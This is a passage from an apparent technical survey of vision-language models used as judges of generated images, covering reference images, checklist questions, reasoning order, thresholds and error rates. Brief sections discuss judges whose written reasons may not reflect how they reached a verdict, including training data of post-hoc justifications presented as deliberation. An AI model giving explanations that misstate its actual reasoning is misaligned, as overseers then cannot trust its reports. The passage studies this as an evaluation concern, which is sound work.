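The results vary by field. Claude accepted only 6 of the 15 unusual physics diagrams and 5 of the 19 unusual flowcharts. GPT-5 did worst on geometry, accepting 17 of 29 unusual drawings, but on charts and flowcharts it accepted the unusual drawings slightly more often than the close matches. The samples are small, but it seems that a drawing doesn't always need to resemble the reference for a strong judge to accept it.

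The reference may cause the penalty, but an unusual construction may also be harder to grade without one. These figures can't separate the two explanations because they come only from runs with a reference. The same judges would have to grade the same 470 drawings without references to see whether the gaps change. If Claude's gap stayed near 28 points, the drawings themselves would be the likely cause, whereas a drop to 5 would mean that most of the penalty comes from the reference.

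The prompt's wording could also be responsible. The SketchJudge prompt requires a match in structure, but some valid alternatives have a different structure, so a judge that follows the prompt literally should reject them. VGI-Bench avoids this contradiction by presenting the reference as one acceptable answer, though it's unclear how much that changes the verdicts.

Whatever the cause, the gap can distort a comparison of generators. Suppose two generators each produce 100 correct diagrams, and 20 of the first generator's diagrams and 50 of the second's differ from the reference. At Claude's acceptance rates, about 83 of the first generator's diagrams would pass, and about 74 of the second's.

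The reference is still worth including, although it can lead a judge to reject correct images that look different from it. Even in geometry, where GPT-5 rejected 12 of the 29 unusual correct drawings, its overall accuracy rose from 68.2% to 77.8% with the reference. The case for a reference is weaker when most correct answers will look different from it, as they might in an open-ended design task.

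Su and colleagues split only the correct drawings, so the split can't show whether a judge accepts a wrong drawing because it looks like the reference. For polished generated images, that mistake may matter more than rejecting a correct image because it looks different.

### Turning the reference into questions

An evaluation can keep overall resemblance from swaying the judge by withholding the reference image and asking about the facts it shows. *Factuality Matters* (Zhuo, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this for StructBench, a set of 1,714 tasks that involve generating or editing charts, tables, mathematical figures and other structured images. GPT-5 describes the important elements of each reference image, breaks the description into separate facts, and turns each fact into a question with a known answer. GPT-5 then answers the questions using the candidate image, and the score depends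 on how well its answers match the known ones.

The questions are open, so for a bar chart, GPT-5 might have to say how many bars there are instead of confirming that there are four. Zhuo and colleagues chose this format because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. Open questions also don't reveal the expected answer, so a judge that tends to say yes can't get the number right without counting.

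Zhuo and colleagues also tested the questions on the reference images, which ought to score 100%. The images scored only about 80% at first, so a generator that reproduced the reference perfectly would have lost about a fifth of its points. Some questions covered several things at once. The researchers split these, which nearly doubled the number of questions, and GPT-5 rewrote the ones that the reference images still failed. After that, the reference images scored over 95%.

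Anyone with reference images can check the judge by having it score the reference itself, but this only shows that the judge accepts a correct image. It doesn't catch questions that almost any chart would pass, such as whether the chart has axes. It also doesn't test whether valid alternatives pass, because the questions came from the reference. If a question asks where the legend is and the expected answer is "top right", a valid chart with its legend at the bottom loses a point. StructBench limits this problem by using long, detailed prompts that leave the generator less freedom. With a short prompt, many of the questions could be about details it doesn't mention.

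The method works well for edits, where a generator could otherwise score highly by changing nothing. Zhuo and colleagues ask each question about both the original image and the correctly edited one. If the expected answer is right for both, the question tests whether the generator preserved the rest of the image, and they give it a weight of 0.1. Questions whose expected answer is right only for the edited image test whether the generator made the change, and these get a weight of 0.9.

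Suppose an edit has 20 questions, 18 testing preservation and 2 testing the change. A generator that returns the original image untouched passes 18 of the 20, or 90%. With weights of 0.1 for preservation and 0.9 for the change, it scores 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 0% = 10%, which much better reflects its failure to make the edit.

Zhuo and colleagues compared the editing models' scores with ratings based on people's preferences and found a correlation above 0.9. That supports using the scores to rank generators, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is right about a single image.

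The scores also depend on the judge, since known answers don't help if it misreads the candidate. With GPT-5 as the judge, Zhuo and colleagues' own editing model scored 56.0%, ahead of GPT-Image (52.2%), Nano Banana (51.6%) and Seedream 4.0 (52.9%). With Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) as the judge, it scored 43.6% and fell behind all three, though by less than 3 points. GPT-5 also wrote the instructions and reasoning in that model's training data, which may have made GPT-5 more likely to approve its output.

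Some images come from code or another exact specification, which allows stricter scoring. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) uses that specification to score edits by fixed rules, so the same edit always gets the same score. This method can't be used for hand-drawn textbook figures, which have no such specification.

### When the reference shows a subject

When the reference image shows a subject, the judge has to decide which differences in the generated image matter. A dog is still the same dog when it turns its head, but not when its markings change. Most general-purpose judges have to make this distinction using only their instructions. *RefVNLI* (2025), from Google Research and Ben-Gurion University, describes a small judge trained specifically for this task.

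The training data come mainly from video, which shows the same subject in different poses and lighting. The researchers cut a subject out of one frame and paired it with another full frame. A pair counted as a match if both frames showed the same dog, for example, and as a mismatch if the second showed a different dog. This gave 338,551 pairs from 44,418 frames, some of them from TV episodes.

Two dogs often differ in many ways at once, so these pairs might not teach a model to notice a small change. The researchers therefore also had a program repaint 30% to 50% of the subject in each of a set of photos, leaving everything else unchanged. They made five versions of each photo and kept the one that had changed most. Pairing the original subject with the repainted photo as a mismatch added 16,572 pairs.

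The judge also has to check the prompt. Gemini wrote a correct caption for each image, and the researchers created wrong ones by swapping captions between images or having Gemini change a single detail. Combining the images and captions gave 1.2 million training examples.

They used these to train PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion parameters. It receives the reference, the prompt and the candidate, and answers with a 1 or a 0 whether the candidate fits the prompt and whether it shows the right subject. The scores come from the probabilities the model assigns to the two digits.

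Separate scores are useful because the two requirements are in tension. An exact copy of the reference keeps the subject but ignores the new scene, while a different dog on a beach fits the scene but loses the subject. With a single score, both images could get 50%, and a reader couldn't tell which requirement each one failed.

The researchers compared the judge with human ratings using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random image people accepted scores higher than a random one they rejected. Guessing gives 50%. The table covers only the score for the subject. The GPT-4o (2024) judge uses the detailed prompts from DreamBench++, an existing benchmark. The last column shows the best of several measures that only compare image features from a pretrained network such as CLIP.

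| Images | RefVNLI | GPT-4o judge | Best feature measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (DreamBench++) | 79.4% | 74.5% | 80.1% |
| People (DreamBench++) | 86.0% | 84.1% | 87.7% |
| Objects (DreamBench++) | 85.7% | 79.4% | 83.4% |
| Two subjects in one image (ImagenHub) | 62.7% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Landmarks (KITTEN) | 82.2% | 89.9% | 90.2% |

RefVNLI beat the much larger GPT-4o judge on everything except landmarks, which were missing from RefVNLI's training data, but its lead on people was small enough to be chance. The feature measures also did surprisingly well. Their column overstates how well they would do in practice, because the best measure varies from row to row and nobody would know in advance which one to use. Still, comparing features takes little compute and apparently works fairly well when there is only one subject. With two subjects, even the best result was only 62.7%.

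Training on both questions was important. A version trained only on the subject question scored 71.2% for people, 14.8 points below the full model. Perhaps the captions taught the model which parts of an image to look at.

The judge has trouble when the reference and the candidate are in different styles, such as a photo and a cartoon, or when the prompt asks for a change to the subject. If someone asks for their red bag in blue, the new colour is correct, but training on repainted photos taught the model to treat such a change as a sign of a different bag.

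A high subject score can also hide copying. Zheng, Misraa and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing Capacity from Multimodal Large Language Models for Subject-driven Generation*, point out that many generators paste the subject into the new scene in its original pose. They compared five generators, including their own, using a program that estimates which way an object faces. For each generator, they measured how often the subject faced within 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees of its direction in the reference, and averaged the four rates. The averages ranged from 35% for their own generator to 49% for OmniGen2. All five scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on a common feature measure of identity, so that measure showed almost none of the difference.

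A generated subject can correctly face the same way as in the reference image, since the prompt may not call for a new pose. The measure also misses pose changes that don't involve turning, such as a dog sitting down. But it does detect when the subject's direction is unchanged, which a judge won't report if it is told only to check that the subject is the same.

The same researchers had seven VLMs rate how well four generators kept the subject, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the generator DreamO, the average rating ranged from 2.46 with Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) to 3.40 with Gemini 3 Flash (2025), a larger gap than any single judge found between the best and worst generators. Still, all seven judges ranked the same generators first and last. Identity ratings therefore seem fairly safe for comparing generators under one judge, but a rating of 3 means little unless the reader knows which judge gave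 it.

### Several references and wrong references

Some tasks have several references because the generator has to combine several subjects, such as a person, a jacket and a street, and two recent benchmarks cover such tasks. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), the judge answers a checklist of questions about each image, and five people answered the same questions while seeing the instruction and all the references. Gemini 3 Pro (2025) agreed with the majority of the five on 85.3% of the 5,924 questions, GPT-5.4 (2026) on 85.4%, and the open Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) on 80.0%.

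Those figures overstate how well the graders agree, because two graders who both say yes most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.64, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 59% of the questions.

*MultiBanana* (2025) compares the scores of a GPT judge and a Gemini judge. Their correlation was 0.65 for following the instruction, but only 0.55 for staying consistent with the references. It seems harder for judges to agree on whether a subject is still the same.

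A problem with several correct answers could also have several references, and the judge could accept a candidate that matches any of them. Two references would be enough for a maze with two routes. A flowchart can have too many valid layouts to draw them all, so extra references would reduce the penalty for unusual answers without removing it. Each extra reference also gives the judge another chance to mistake a wrong answer for a match.

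If the reference image is wrong, a better judge doesn't necessarily help. When the reference shows a molecule with nine carbon atoms instead of eight, a judge that compares carefully will reject correct drawings and accept those with the same mistake. A judge that also solves the problem might notice the conflict, but a prompt that calls the reference canonical instructs it to trust the reference.

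In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), thirteen VLMs labelled 200 items from text alone, then with a fitting image, and then with a misleading one. Some prompts included an instruction to ignore the image. As the paper's subtitle puts it, irrelevant context "destabilises VLM judges without informing them". Those images were background, though, and a judge has much more reason to rely on an image that the prompt presents as the answer.

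Zhuo and colleagues' check wouldn't catch a wrong reference either. The questions come from the reference, so if it wrongly shows a molecule with nine carbon atoms, the stored answer would also be nine and the molecule would pass. Someone has to compare the reference with the task, as Su and colleagues' three raters did for all 300 problems.

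## Reasoning first, then yes or no

Even a correct reference helps little if the judge gives its verdict before comparing the images. A VLM writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt, the images and the tokens already written. The observation that the mark for 40 is labelled 50 can therefore affect the yes or no only if the judge writes it first.

Let x be the prompt and images, r the written reasoning and v the verdict. A judge that answers first draws its verdict from P(v | x), which doesn't involve r at all. A judge that reasons first draws r from P(r | x) and then the verdict from P(v | x, r), so its chance of saying yes is an average over all the reasoning it might have written:

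chance of yes = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(yes | x, r)

Reasoning first helps most when the check takes several steps. To grade a bar chart, the judge has to read the axis, read the height of each bar and compare those heights with what the task asks for. A judge that answers first has to do all of that in the computation for a single token. Written reasoning lets it do one step at a time and use the earlier results. But if the judge misreads a bar as 68, the rest of its reasoning will probably use that wrong value.

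If a model gives its verdict v first, it samples the explanation r from P(r | x, v), so the explanation depends on the verdict. After writing "correct", a model tends to continue with reasons why the image is correct. The explanation may still help a person find the fault in a rejected image, but it can't change the verdict.

The order of the input can matter too. Lin and colleagues point out that in many VLMs a token can draw only on the tokens before it. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, places the image before the question, so the question can't affect how the model processes the image. They trained a model in which image and question influence each other, and found that it worked better. This is some reason to put the task before the images in a judge's prompt, though they changed the model rather than the prompt order.

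### Formats that put the verdict first

Some published judges answer before giving their reasons. In VGI-Bench, He and colleagues ask for a JSON object with a "success" field, followed by a "reasoning" field of two or three sentences. One of their prompts for grading videos also puts the score before the reasons.

The SketchJudge format goes further by requiring the judge, after it fills in "is_correct", to count the errors before naming any. Su and colleagues also require a count of zero and an empty list whenever "is_correct" is true. A judge that writes "true" and then detects a mislabelled axis has no valid way to report it. That may be why Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed the student's bar chart, although it may never have detected the wrong label.

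Putting the answer before the reasoning is an easy mistake to overlook, because the order of fields in a JSON object doesn't affect how a program reads it. Moving the reasoning field to the front is an easy fix.

GenExam uses the safer order. Wang and colleagues have the judge describe everything in the candidate image before it answers any question. For each question, the judge then identifies the subject knowledge it needs and what to look up in the reference, checks the candidate, and finally answers 1 or 0. Describing the image first may help for the same reason it helped Phi-4-Multimodal with the colour of the laptop.

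He et al. also use reasoning first elsewhere in their video grading. Separate calls comment on short runs of frames, and a final call uses all the comments to count the violations of each rule. The final call receives no images, so it can't correct errors in the comments, such as a missed collision.

### Reasoning before the reply starts

Many recent VLMs generate reasoning before their visible reply. For these models, a format that starts with the verdict does less harm, because the model has already written its reasoning by then. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge in VGI-Bench, can work this way. Qwen2.5-VL-72B doesn't generate reasoning before its reply, so with the SketchJudge format it answers without any written reasoning.

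Hidden reasoning makes a judge harder to audit. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't show users the model's full reasoning, so a person checking a verdict usually sees only the short explanation in the reply. The model writes that explanation separately, and the reasons it gives may differ from those in the hidden reasoning.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini have a setting for how much hidden reasoning they do. Wang and colleagues tried four levels on the 250 GenExam images that experts had graded.

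| Judge (2025) | Reasoning effort | Checklist answers that were right | Correlation with experts' overall ratings | Cost per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 84.2% | 0.79 | 1.44 cents | 35 s |
| GPT-5 | low | 88.5% | 0.84 | 2.42 cents | 72 s |
| GPT-5 | medium | 86.7% | 0.84 | 3.89 cents | 101 s |
| GPT-5 | high | 87.6% | 0.83 | 6.54 cents | 186 s |
| GPT-5-mini | minimal | 79.0% | 0.72 | 0.39 cents | 11 s |
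| GPT-5-mini | low | 84.3% | 0.78 | 0.52 cents | 19 s |
| GPT-5-mini | medium | 84.2% | 0.82 | 0.79 cents | 36 s |
| GPT-5-mini | high | 83.4% | 0.78 | 1.96 cents | 119 s |

Both models gain four to five points between minimal and low effort, and neither gets more answers right at higher effort. GPT-5's gain is about 74 more right answers out of roughly 1,700, which is too many to be chance. The differences between low, medium and high are at most 30 or so answers, which could be chance, especially since errors tend to cluster in the same images. The results therefore don't establish that long reasoning makes GPT-5 worse, but they do suggest that it isn't worth paying for here. Grading all 17 generators on all 1,000 prompts would cost about $410 at low effort and $1,110 at high effort.

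All four settings use the same prompt, which has the judge write out its reasoning before each score, so even the minimal setting includes written reasoning. The table therefore measures what hidden reasoning adds to it. A judge that had to answer with only a 1 or 0 might do considerably worse than 84.2%.

Wang and colleagues gave the same prompt to models without hidden reasoning, and these did badly. GPT-4o (2024) got 68.5% of the answers right and GPT-4.1 (2025) got 71.2%. The small reasoning model o4-mini (2025) got 84.7%, at about the same cost per image as GPT-4.1. Asking a model to reason step by step seems to be a poor substitute for training it to do so, though these models also differ in other ways.

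The open model Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) allows a closer comparison because it comes in two versions, one trained to reason at length and one that replies directly. The reasoning version got 75.1% of the answers right, against 71.6% for the other, but it took three times as long and its correlation with the experts' ratings was slightly lower, at 0.58 against 0.62. Intern-S1, another large open model that reasons before it replies, got only 57.0% right, perhaps because reasoning can't help much when a model misreads the picture to begin with.

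### The step-by-step prompt that hid its steps

SketchJudge seems to suggest the opposite. Su and colleagues tested a step-by-step prompt on three judges from 2025, and all three were less accurate with it than with the basic prompt.

| Judge | Accuracy, basic → step by step | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% → 76.2% | 26.3% → 35.1% | 18.8% → 14.1% |
| GLM-4.6V | 69.2% → 64.6% | 49.4% → 54.7% | 14.9% → 18.7% |
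| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.4% → 66.0% | 51.1% → 54.3% | 18.5% → 16.5% |

Su and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning amplifies early misreadings of a sketch, which then carry through to the verdict. That could well happen, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Their appendix describes the prompt as making the model spell out its reasoning, but the prompt actually instructs the model to keep its reasoning to itself and return only the JSON object, which still begins with the verdict.

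Qwen2.5-VL-72B had no place to write out such reasoning, so its small drop in accuracy can't come from an early misreading that led to further errors in later steps. The drop must have another cause or be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it replies, but it can also do that with the basic prompt. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an instruction to reason and provides very little evidence about the effect of written reasoning.

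The instruction may have made the judges stricter. It lists four checks, and the last includes looking for conceptual or procedural flaws, which may lead a judge to find flaws in a correct drawing. With this prompt, Gemini rejected about 41 more of the 470 correct drawings and accepted about 26 fewer of the 545 wrong ones. The drop in its accuracy is so small that it might be chance, but the rise in its FNR almost certainly isn't. Qwen changed in the same direction, but by less. Greater strictness doesn't explain GLM-4.6V's results, because it rejected more correct drawings but also accepted more wrong ones.

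A direct test would use one prompt and one set of images and change only the position of the reasoning field. It would work best on a model without hidden reasoning, because otherwise the model could reason before the verdict in both versions.

### Whether the reasons match the verdict

Putting the reasons first lets them shape the verdict but doesn't guarantee that they do. A model may lean towards yes from the start and then write reasons that support that answer.

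The training of one judge shows how this could happen. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to compare two to four written answers about an image, reason about them, and then pick the best. This judge grades text, not generated images. The researchers needed examples of good reasoning to start from, but the available VLMs weren't reliable enough to write them. They had a text-only reasoning model write them instead, using a description of each image and a hint about which answer was right. A language model then removed any mention of the hint.

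In the roughly 3,000 resulting examples, the reasons come before the choice. But the model that wrote the reasons had already been given the choice, so the judge learned from justifications presented as deliberation.

In the second stage of training, the judge practised on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions and earned a reward for each reply:

reward = 0.9 · (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) + 0.1 · (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0)

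This formula doesn't include the content of the reasoning, so a judge that gets the colour of a car wrong but still picks the right answer earns the full reward. The method did produce better choices. Pi and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o (2024) by 9.9% on a benchmark for such judges. That result doesn't measure whether the reasons were true or whether the choices depended on them.

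The overlap scores that Su and colleagues computed for the judges' error lists offer a partial check on the reasons themselves. If P is the set of error types that the judge lists for a drawing and G is the annotators' set, then

overlap = 2 · |G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|)

If the annotators found a missing label and a wrong scale, and the judge reports a missing label and a wrong chart type, the overlap is 2 · 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5, or 50 out of 100. GPT-5 (2025) averaged 61 overall but 46 on geometry, even though 78% of its geometry verdicts were right. It must have reached a fair number of those correct verdicts for reasons that the annotators didn't share.

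Some of the mismatch arises because the categories can be hard to tell apart. Three non-experts who graded 160 of the drawings had an overlap of 66 with the annotators, and 49 on geometry, so GPT-5 was not far behind the non-experts. Still, anyone using a judge's explanations, for instance to tell a designer what to fix, needs to check them separately from the verdicts.

To test whether the reasoning influences the verdict, a researcher with an open model can edit the written reasoning, changing "the Science bar reaches 88" to "the Science bar reaches 70", and have the model write only the verdict that follows. If the verdict hardly ever changes, the reasoning has little influence on it. A simpler check is to give the reasoning to a person who can't see the images or the verdict, and ask which verdict it supports. This catches replies that describe a serious error but end with a yes. It can't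 catch reasons that the judge made up to suit its answer.

### Getting a verdict out of the reply

A program has to turn the judge's reply into a yes or a no. When the reply includes reasoning, the program can't just search for "yes", because the judge might write "yes, all four bars are there, but the axis is wrong". Searching for "correct" is worse, since the program will also find it inside "incorrect". The verdict needs a fixed place, such as the last line or a named field. Su and colleagues used a clean-up script that takes the final JSON object in each reply.

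Evaluators usually cap the length of a reply, so a judge that reasons first may reach the cap before it gives a verdict. A judge that answers first would still have given its verdict, even if the cap cut off its reasoning.

How an evaluator counts replies without a readable verdict can noticeably change the result. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 images and returns 600 yeses, 350 noes and 50 such replies.

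| Treatment of the 50 replies | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| count them as no | 60.0% |
| leave them out | 63.2% |
| count them as yes | 65.0% |

Leaving out the replies that hit the cap probably biases the pass rate. Complicated images tend to need longer reasoning, so their replies are more likely to be left out, and the remaining images would be slightly easier. Rerunning the judge with a higher cap avoids this and takes little compute when there are only 50 replies to redo.

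The judge may also be unable to answer, such as when a label is too blurred to read. If the prompt permits only yes and no, the judge has to guess, and the guess looks the same as a confident verdict in the results. A third option such as "cannot tell", like the "irrelevant" in Ban and colleagues' checklists, keeps these cases visible. Counting it as a no makes sense when the image is supposed to be readable, as in an exam diagram, because an illegible label is itself a fault. If the problem is with the judge, for instance because it received the image at too low a resolution, the generator shouldn't lose points, and it's better to have a person check the image. The share of "cannot tell" answers belongs next to the pass rate in both cases, because a judge could otherwise look very accurate by avoiding every hard image.

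### From a probability to a verdict

A judge's written yes hides how close the decision was. Before the model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and VQAScore uses that number directly. Lin and colleagues turn a description t into a question q(t), which asks whether the figure shows t and requests a yes or no. The score for an image i is

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, q(t))

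This is the yes-probability. Computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which open models provide and some commercial services don't.

The raw number can be misleading, because the model may give part of the probability to other tokens, such as "yes" in lower case or "The". If "Yes" has 0.45, "No" has 0.15 and everything else has 0.40, the raw yes-probability is below one half, although the model clearly prefers yes to no. Dividing by the sum of the two answers corrects for this:

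p = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No")) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The judge then accepts the image if p is at least a threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the verdict is whichever of the two words the model gives the higher probability, but another value may work better. Suppose a judge gives five correct images the probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45, and five wrong images 0.88, 0.65, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05.

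| Threshold τ | Correct images rejected (FNR) | Wrong images accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0.7 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.9 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Raising the threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two mistakes without adding any. Raising it further to 0.9 means accepting fewer wrong diagrams but rejecting more good ones, which may be worthwhile if accepting a wrong diagram is the worse mistake. Choosing τ well requires images that people have already labelled, and a value that suits one model or prompt may not suit another.

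Written reasoning makes the yes-probability less informative. Once the judge has written that the axis is wrong and the chart therefore fails, the probability of "yes" as the next word will usually be close to zero, even if the judge's reading of the axis was very uncertain. The probability then mostly measures whether the verdict agrees with the reasoning. An evaluator who wants a graded score from a single short call therefore has to leave out the reasoning. An evaluator who keeps it can recover the uncertainty by running the judge several times with some randomness and counting the verdicts. If seven runs out of ten end in yes, that gives a rough estimate of 0.7 for the sum over r given earlier, but it takes ten times as much compute as one run.

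For exam diagrams, that seems a bad trade. Wang and colleagues report that VQAScore had a correlation of only 0.18 with the experts' ratings on the 250 GenExam images, barely better than CLIPScore. The GPT-5 judge reached 0.84, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using probabilities, because VQAScore also uses a single question about the whole prompt and no reference. In addition, GenExam prompts are exam questions averaging 75 words, so the model would have to solve the problem to judge whether the figure shows the answer.

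### Averaging over narrow questions

Yes-probabilities may work better when each question is small. Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested this on a different task, in which a model has to pick the one image out of ten that shows the intended meaning of a word. For "mortar construction", the right image shows building paste and not a weapon. In one of their methods, a language model writes a definition and splits it into yes-or-no questions about visible objects, attributes and states. A VLM then gives each image a yes-probability pₖ for each of the n questions, and the image with the highest average wins:

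score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

They compared this with ranking the images by the whole definition at once. Both methods used Gemma-3-12B, an open VLM from 2025.

| Target | Word in its context only | Whole definition | Narrow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly nouns | 75.6% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| verbs | 59.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| named people, places and things | 62.8% | 64.6% | 56.7% |

Splitting the definition helped with verbs but hurt with named entities. Kwon and colleagues examined 50 of the mistakes on named entities and found that in 76% of them the questions didn't separate the candidates. If two candidates are both films, asking whether the image shows a film poster doesn't help. Narrow questions work only if they ask about the details that distinguish a right image from a wrong one, and the same is true of a checklist for a molecule. The method also took about 3.7 times as long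 on the noun task as scoring each image once.

Ranking images doesn't need a threshold, because only the order of the scores matters. An average is a reasonable score for ranking, but a poor basis for a verdict when one flaw spoils the image. Suppose a diagram gets 0.95 on six questions and 0.05 on the seventh, because one arrow points the wrong way. The average is 0.82, which would pass at most thresholds. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95⁶ × 0.05 ≈ 0.04, and taking the lowest gives 0.05, so either method would reject the diagram. Multiplication penalises long checklists, though, since even fourteen answers at 0.95 multiply to only 0.49. Taking the lowest value avoids that problem, but a single misread detail is still enough to reject a correct image.

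## Leniency and strictness

Any judge becomes stricter when one bad answer is enough to fail an image. When judges give a single verdict on the whole image, some lean lenient and others strict. Su and colleagues measured how often each of their 16 judges passed bad images and how often it failed good ones, with the reference image in the prompt. The table shows results for eight of the judges.

| Judge (2025) | FNR (correct drawings rejected) | FPR (wrong drawings accepted) |
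|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 55.7% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 32.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.6% | 81.1% |

Nine of the 16 judges had a higher FNR than FPR, and the other seven had a higher FPR. The most extreme judges in both directions are small open models, so small judges aren't necessarily lenient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 have similar accuracies (73.0% and 74.6%), but Claude accepted almost twice as many wrong drawings.

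The same judge can also be lenient in one field and strict in another. GPT-5 accepted 26.7% of the wrong charts and rejected only 5.6% of the correct ones, but it accepted only 5.9% of the wrong flowcharts and rejected 36.2% of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted 37.9% of the wrong charts but rejected 83.3% of the correct physics diagrams. An overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks and can be far off for a benchmark with a different mix.

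### Rates on generated images

In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested judges on generated images instead of student drawings. Their prompts combine things the image must show with things it must not, as in "a non-red cup". Three people labelled each of 600 images, and the majority accepted 206. The judges had no reference image. They answered a separate question about each object and each statement in the prompt, and an image passed only if all the answers were right. The rates below are calculated from their reported precision and recall.

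| Judge | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 18% | 8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B (2025) | 21% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 22% | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 43% | 8% |
| mPLUG (2022) | 83% | 4% |

All of these judges err more towards strictness than leniency, partly because a single wrong answer fails the image. But Qwen3-VL-32B accepted about half of the missing details as present in Ban and colleagues' labelled set, where the prompts were much longer.

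Qwen3-VL-8B's leniency varies even more from one task to another. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether VLMs accept images with wrong Qur'an citations, using 600 images for each of three kinds of error. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted between 79% and 87% of them, depending on the kind. Checking a citation, unlike checking a cup's color, requires knowing the text, and the model may tend to accept what it can't check.

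Newer models did far better on the same images. GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) accepted between 2% and 11%, and GPT-5.5 (2026) accepted none. But an FPR of zero is only impressive if the model also accepts correct citations. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an FPR of zero on student drawings because it rejects almost everything.

### What the errors do to a pass rate

Most readers of a benchmark see only the pass rate, which mixes both kinds of error. Let p be the share of a generator's images that are really correct. The judge passes a share 1 − FNR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so the pass rate q is

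q = p·(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)·FPR

In SketchJudge, GPT-5 accepts 80.2% of correct images and 23.1% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a generator whose images are correct 20% of the time would have an apparent success rate of 0.2 × 0.802 + 0.8 × 0.231 ≈ 34.5%. Other judges would give very different success rates for the same images.

| Judge (2025) | Pass rate if 20% are correct | Pass rate if 40% are correct | Reported gap |
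|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.5% | 45.9% | 11.4 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.1% | 54.6% | 9.5 points |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 17.1% | 23.9% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.6% | 86.0% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.04 points |

The true gap between the two generators is 20 points, and every judge makes it look smaller. Writing the formula for both generators and subtracting one from the other shows why:

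q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂)·(1 − FNR − FPR)

For GPT-5, the last factor is 1 − 0.198 − 0.231 = 0.571, so a little over half of any gap between generators remains. For Gemma-3-4B, it is 0.123. Even with 1,000 images per generator, a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, so Gemma-3-4B might rank the worse generator first.

Doubao's pass rate of 17.1% is the closest to the true 20%, but only by coincidence, because it rejects more than half of the correct images and accepts enough wrong ones to offset most of those rejections. When 40% of the images are correct, the wrong acceptances offset far fewer of the rejections, and its pass rate is only 23.9%. A pass rate that matches human labels on one generator is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

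With GPT-5's rates, the pass rate can only range from 23.1%, for a generator that gets every image wrong, to 80.2%, for one that gets every image right. It overstates a generator's accuracy when fewer than about 54% of the images are correct and understates it when more are. Someone who knows a judge's error rates can estimate p by solving the formula for it.

All this assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every generator. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found a case where it doesn't. He compared an image generator with a version of it trained further with rewards for correct images. The trained version made one image per prompt. The original made 16, and a VLM picked the one it scored highest. People who looked at 796 of these images put the trained version 5.5 points ahead, but with Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) as the judge, there was no gap.

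The judge accepted more of the mistakes among the picked images, probably because a VLM had already chosen those images and the mistakes left among them tend to be ones a VLM doesn't notice. A judge based on an object detector made the opposite mistake. It rejected more of the original generator's correct images than of the trained version's, so it put the gap between the two generators at almost twice what people saw.

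Even a modest difference in a judge's false positive rate (FPR) between two generators can make them look unequal when they are equally accurate. Suppose both generators get 20% of their images right, and the judge rejects 20% of the correct images from each. If it accepts 35% of the first generator's wrong images and 15% of the second's, their pass rates will be 44% and 28%.

### Differences the judge doesn't see

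A judge can't reject an image for an error that it doesn't see. Li, Wei and colleagues concluded in *VL-RewardBench* (2024) that failing to see errors was the main weakness of VLM judges. Each of their 1,250 test items contains a question about an image and two written answers, and the judge picks the better answer. Judges were wrong on more than 67% of the items that depended on whether an object was present or what it was, and on 41.8% of the reasoning problems.

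Li and colleagues selected the two groups differently, which makes the comparison less clear than it looks. They kept a perception item only if four small VLMs had all misjudged it, but didn't filter the reasoning problems this way. Error rates above 50% on a choice between two answers are a sign of that selection. Google's Gemini models of the time judged more than 95% of randomly drawn items correctly. So the benchmark shows that judges had serious perception problems, but not that these were more common than reasoning problems.

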